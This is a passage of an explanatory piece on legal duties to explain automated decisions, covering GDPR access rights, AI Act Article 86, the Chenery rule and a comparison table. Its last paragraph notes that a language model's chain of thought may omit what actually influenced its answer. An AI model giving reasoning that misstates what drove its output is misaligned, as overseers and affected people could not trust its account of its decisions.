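> We used your income and your postcode. We would have approved the loan if your income had been above 40,000 and your postcode had been on our list. Neither change would have been enough by itself.

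This would help the applicant more than the American notice if the lender described both changes together. The lender's first sentence would still need separate evidence, because a description of changes can't show whether the program read the postcode.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted CK to have. Austria therefore can't keep its general rule denying access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

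This arrangement also lets someone other than the company check whether its explanation is true. That matters in cases like CK's, where the information she received didn't match the assessment that led to her being refused.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right doesn't cover decisions where a human has real discretion over the outcome. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision-making process and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

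Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the first three sections of the act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

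A lender could still argue that its model won't legally be high-risk until December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It might also rely on a grace period for systems already in use whose design doesn't change significantly. An applicant who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 would have a reasonable but uncertain case.

### Reasons an agency gave at the time

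US administrative law has a different rule. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision.

The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company, citing earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the refusal. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's experience with reorganisations justified it, but the court would not consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the decision. The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time based on its experience, and the court upheld the new decision in 1947.

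Suppose a federal agency refused a disaster loan because of the applicant's postcode, and its lawyers later showed that the applicant had too much debt. A court would not uphold the refusal on the basis of the debt, even if that was an excellent reason to refuse. The agency would have to decide again, and could then refuse because of the debt.

Agencies therefore have an incentive to state every ground they may need. When the CFPB withdrew its circulars, it gave three reasons in the Federal Register and described them as independent, so that it could try to defend the decision on any one of them.

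The *Chenery* rule concerns stated reasons, which may differ from real motives. Courts rarely investigate what officials were thinking, but in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that reason was contrived.

### Causes, justifications or both

| Duty | Does it require the causes of the decision? | Does it require a justification? |
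|---|---|---|
| US credit notice | Yes, the principal factors | No |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, the data used and the method actually applied | No, but people can use the explanation to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
| *Chenery* rule | Only in part: the grounds stated at the time, and rarely the real motives | Yes, those grounds must support the decision |

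A method can therefore suit one legal duty but not another. An accurate attribution calculated a month after a lender refuses credit could support a credit notice, because the notice only has to identify the factors the lender used. An agency couldn't use the same kind of calculation to justify its decision on a ground it had never stated.

A language model's chain of thought has the opposite problem. If officials adopted it as their reasons when they made a decision, it would meet *Chenery*'s timing requirement, and a court might uphold the decision if the reasons were good. But the same text could be useless for a credit notice, because it may leave out what influenced the model's answer.
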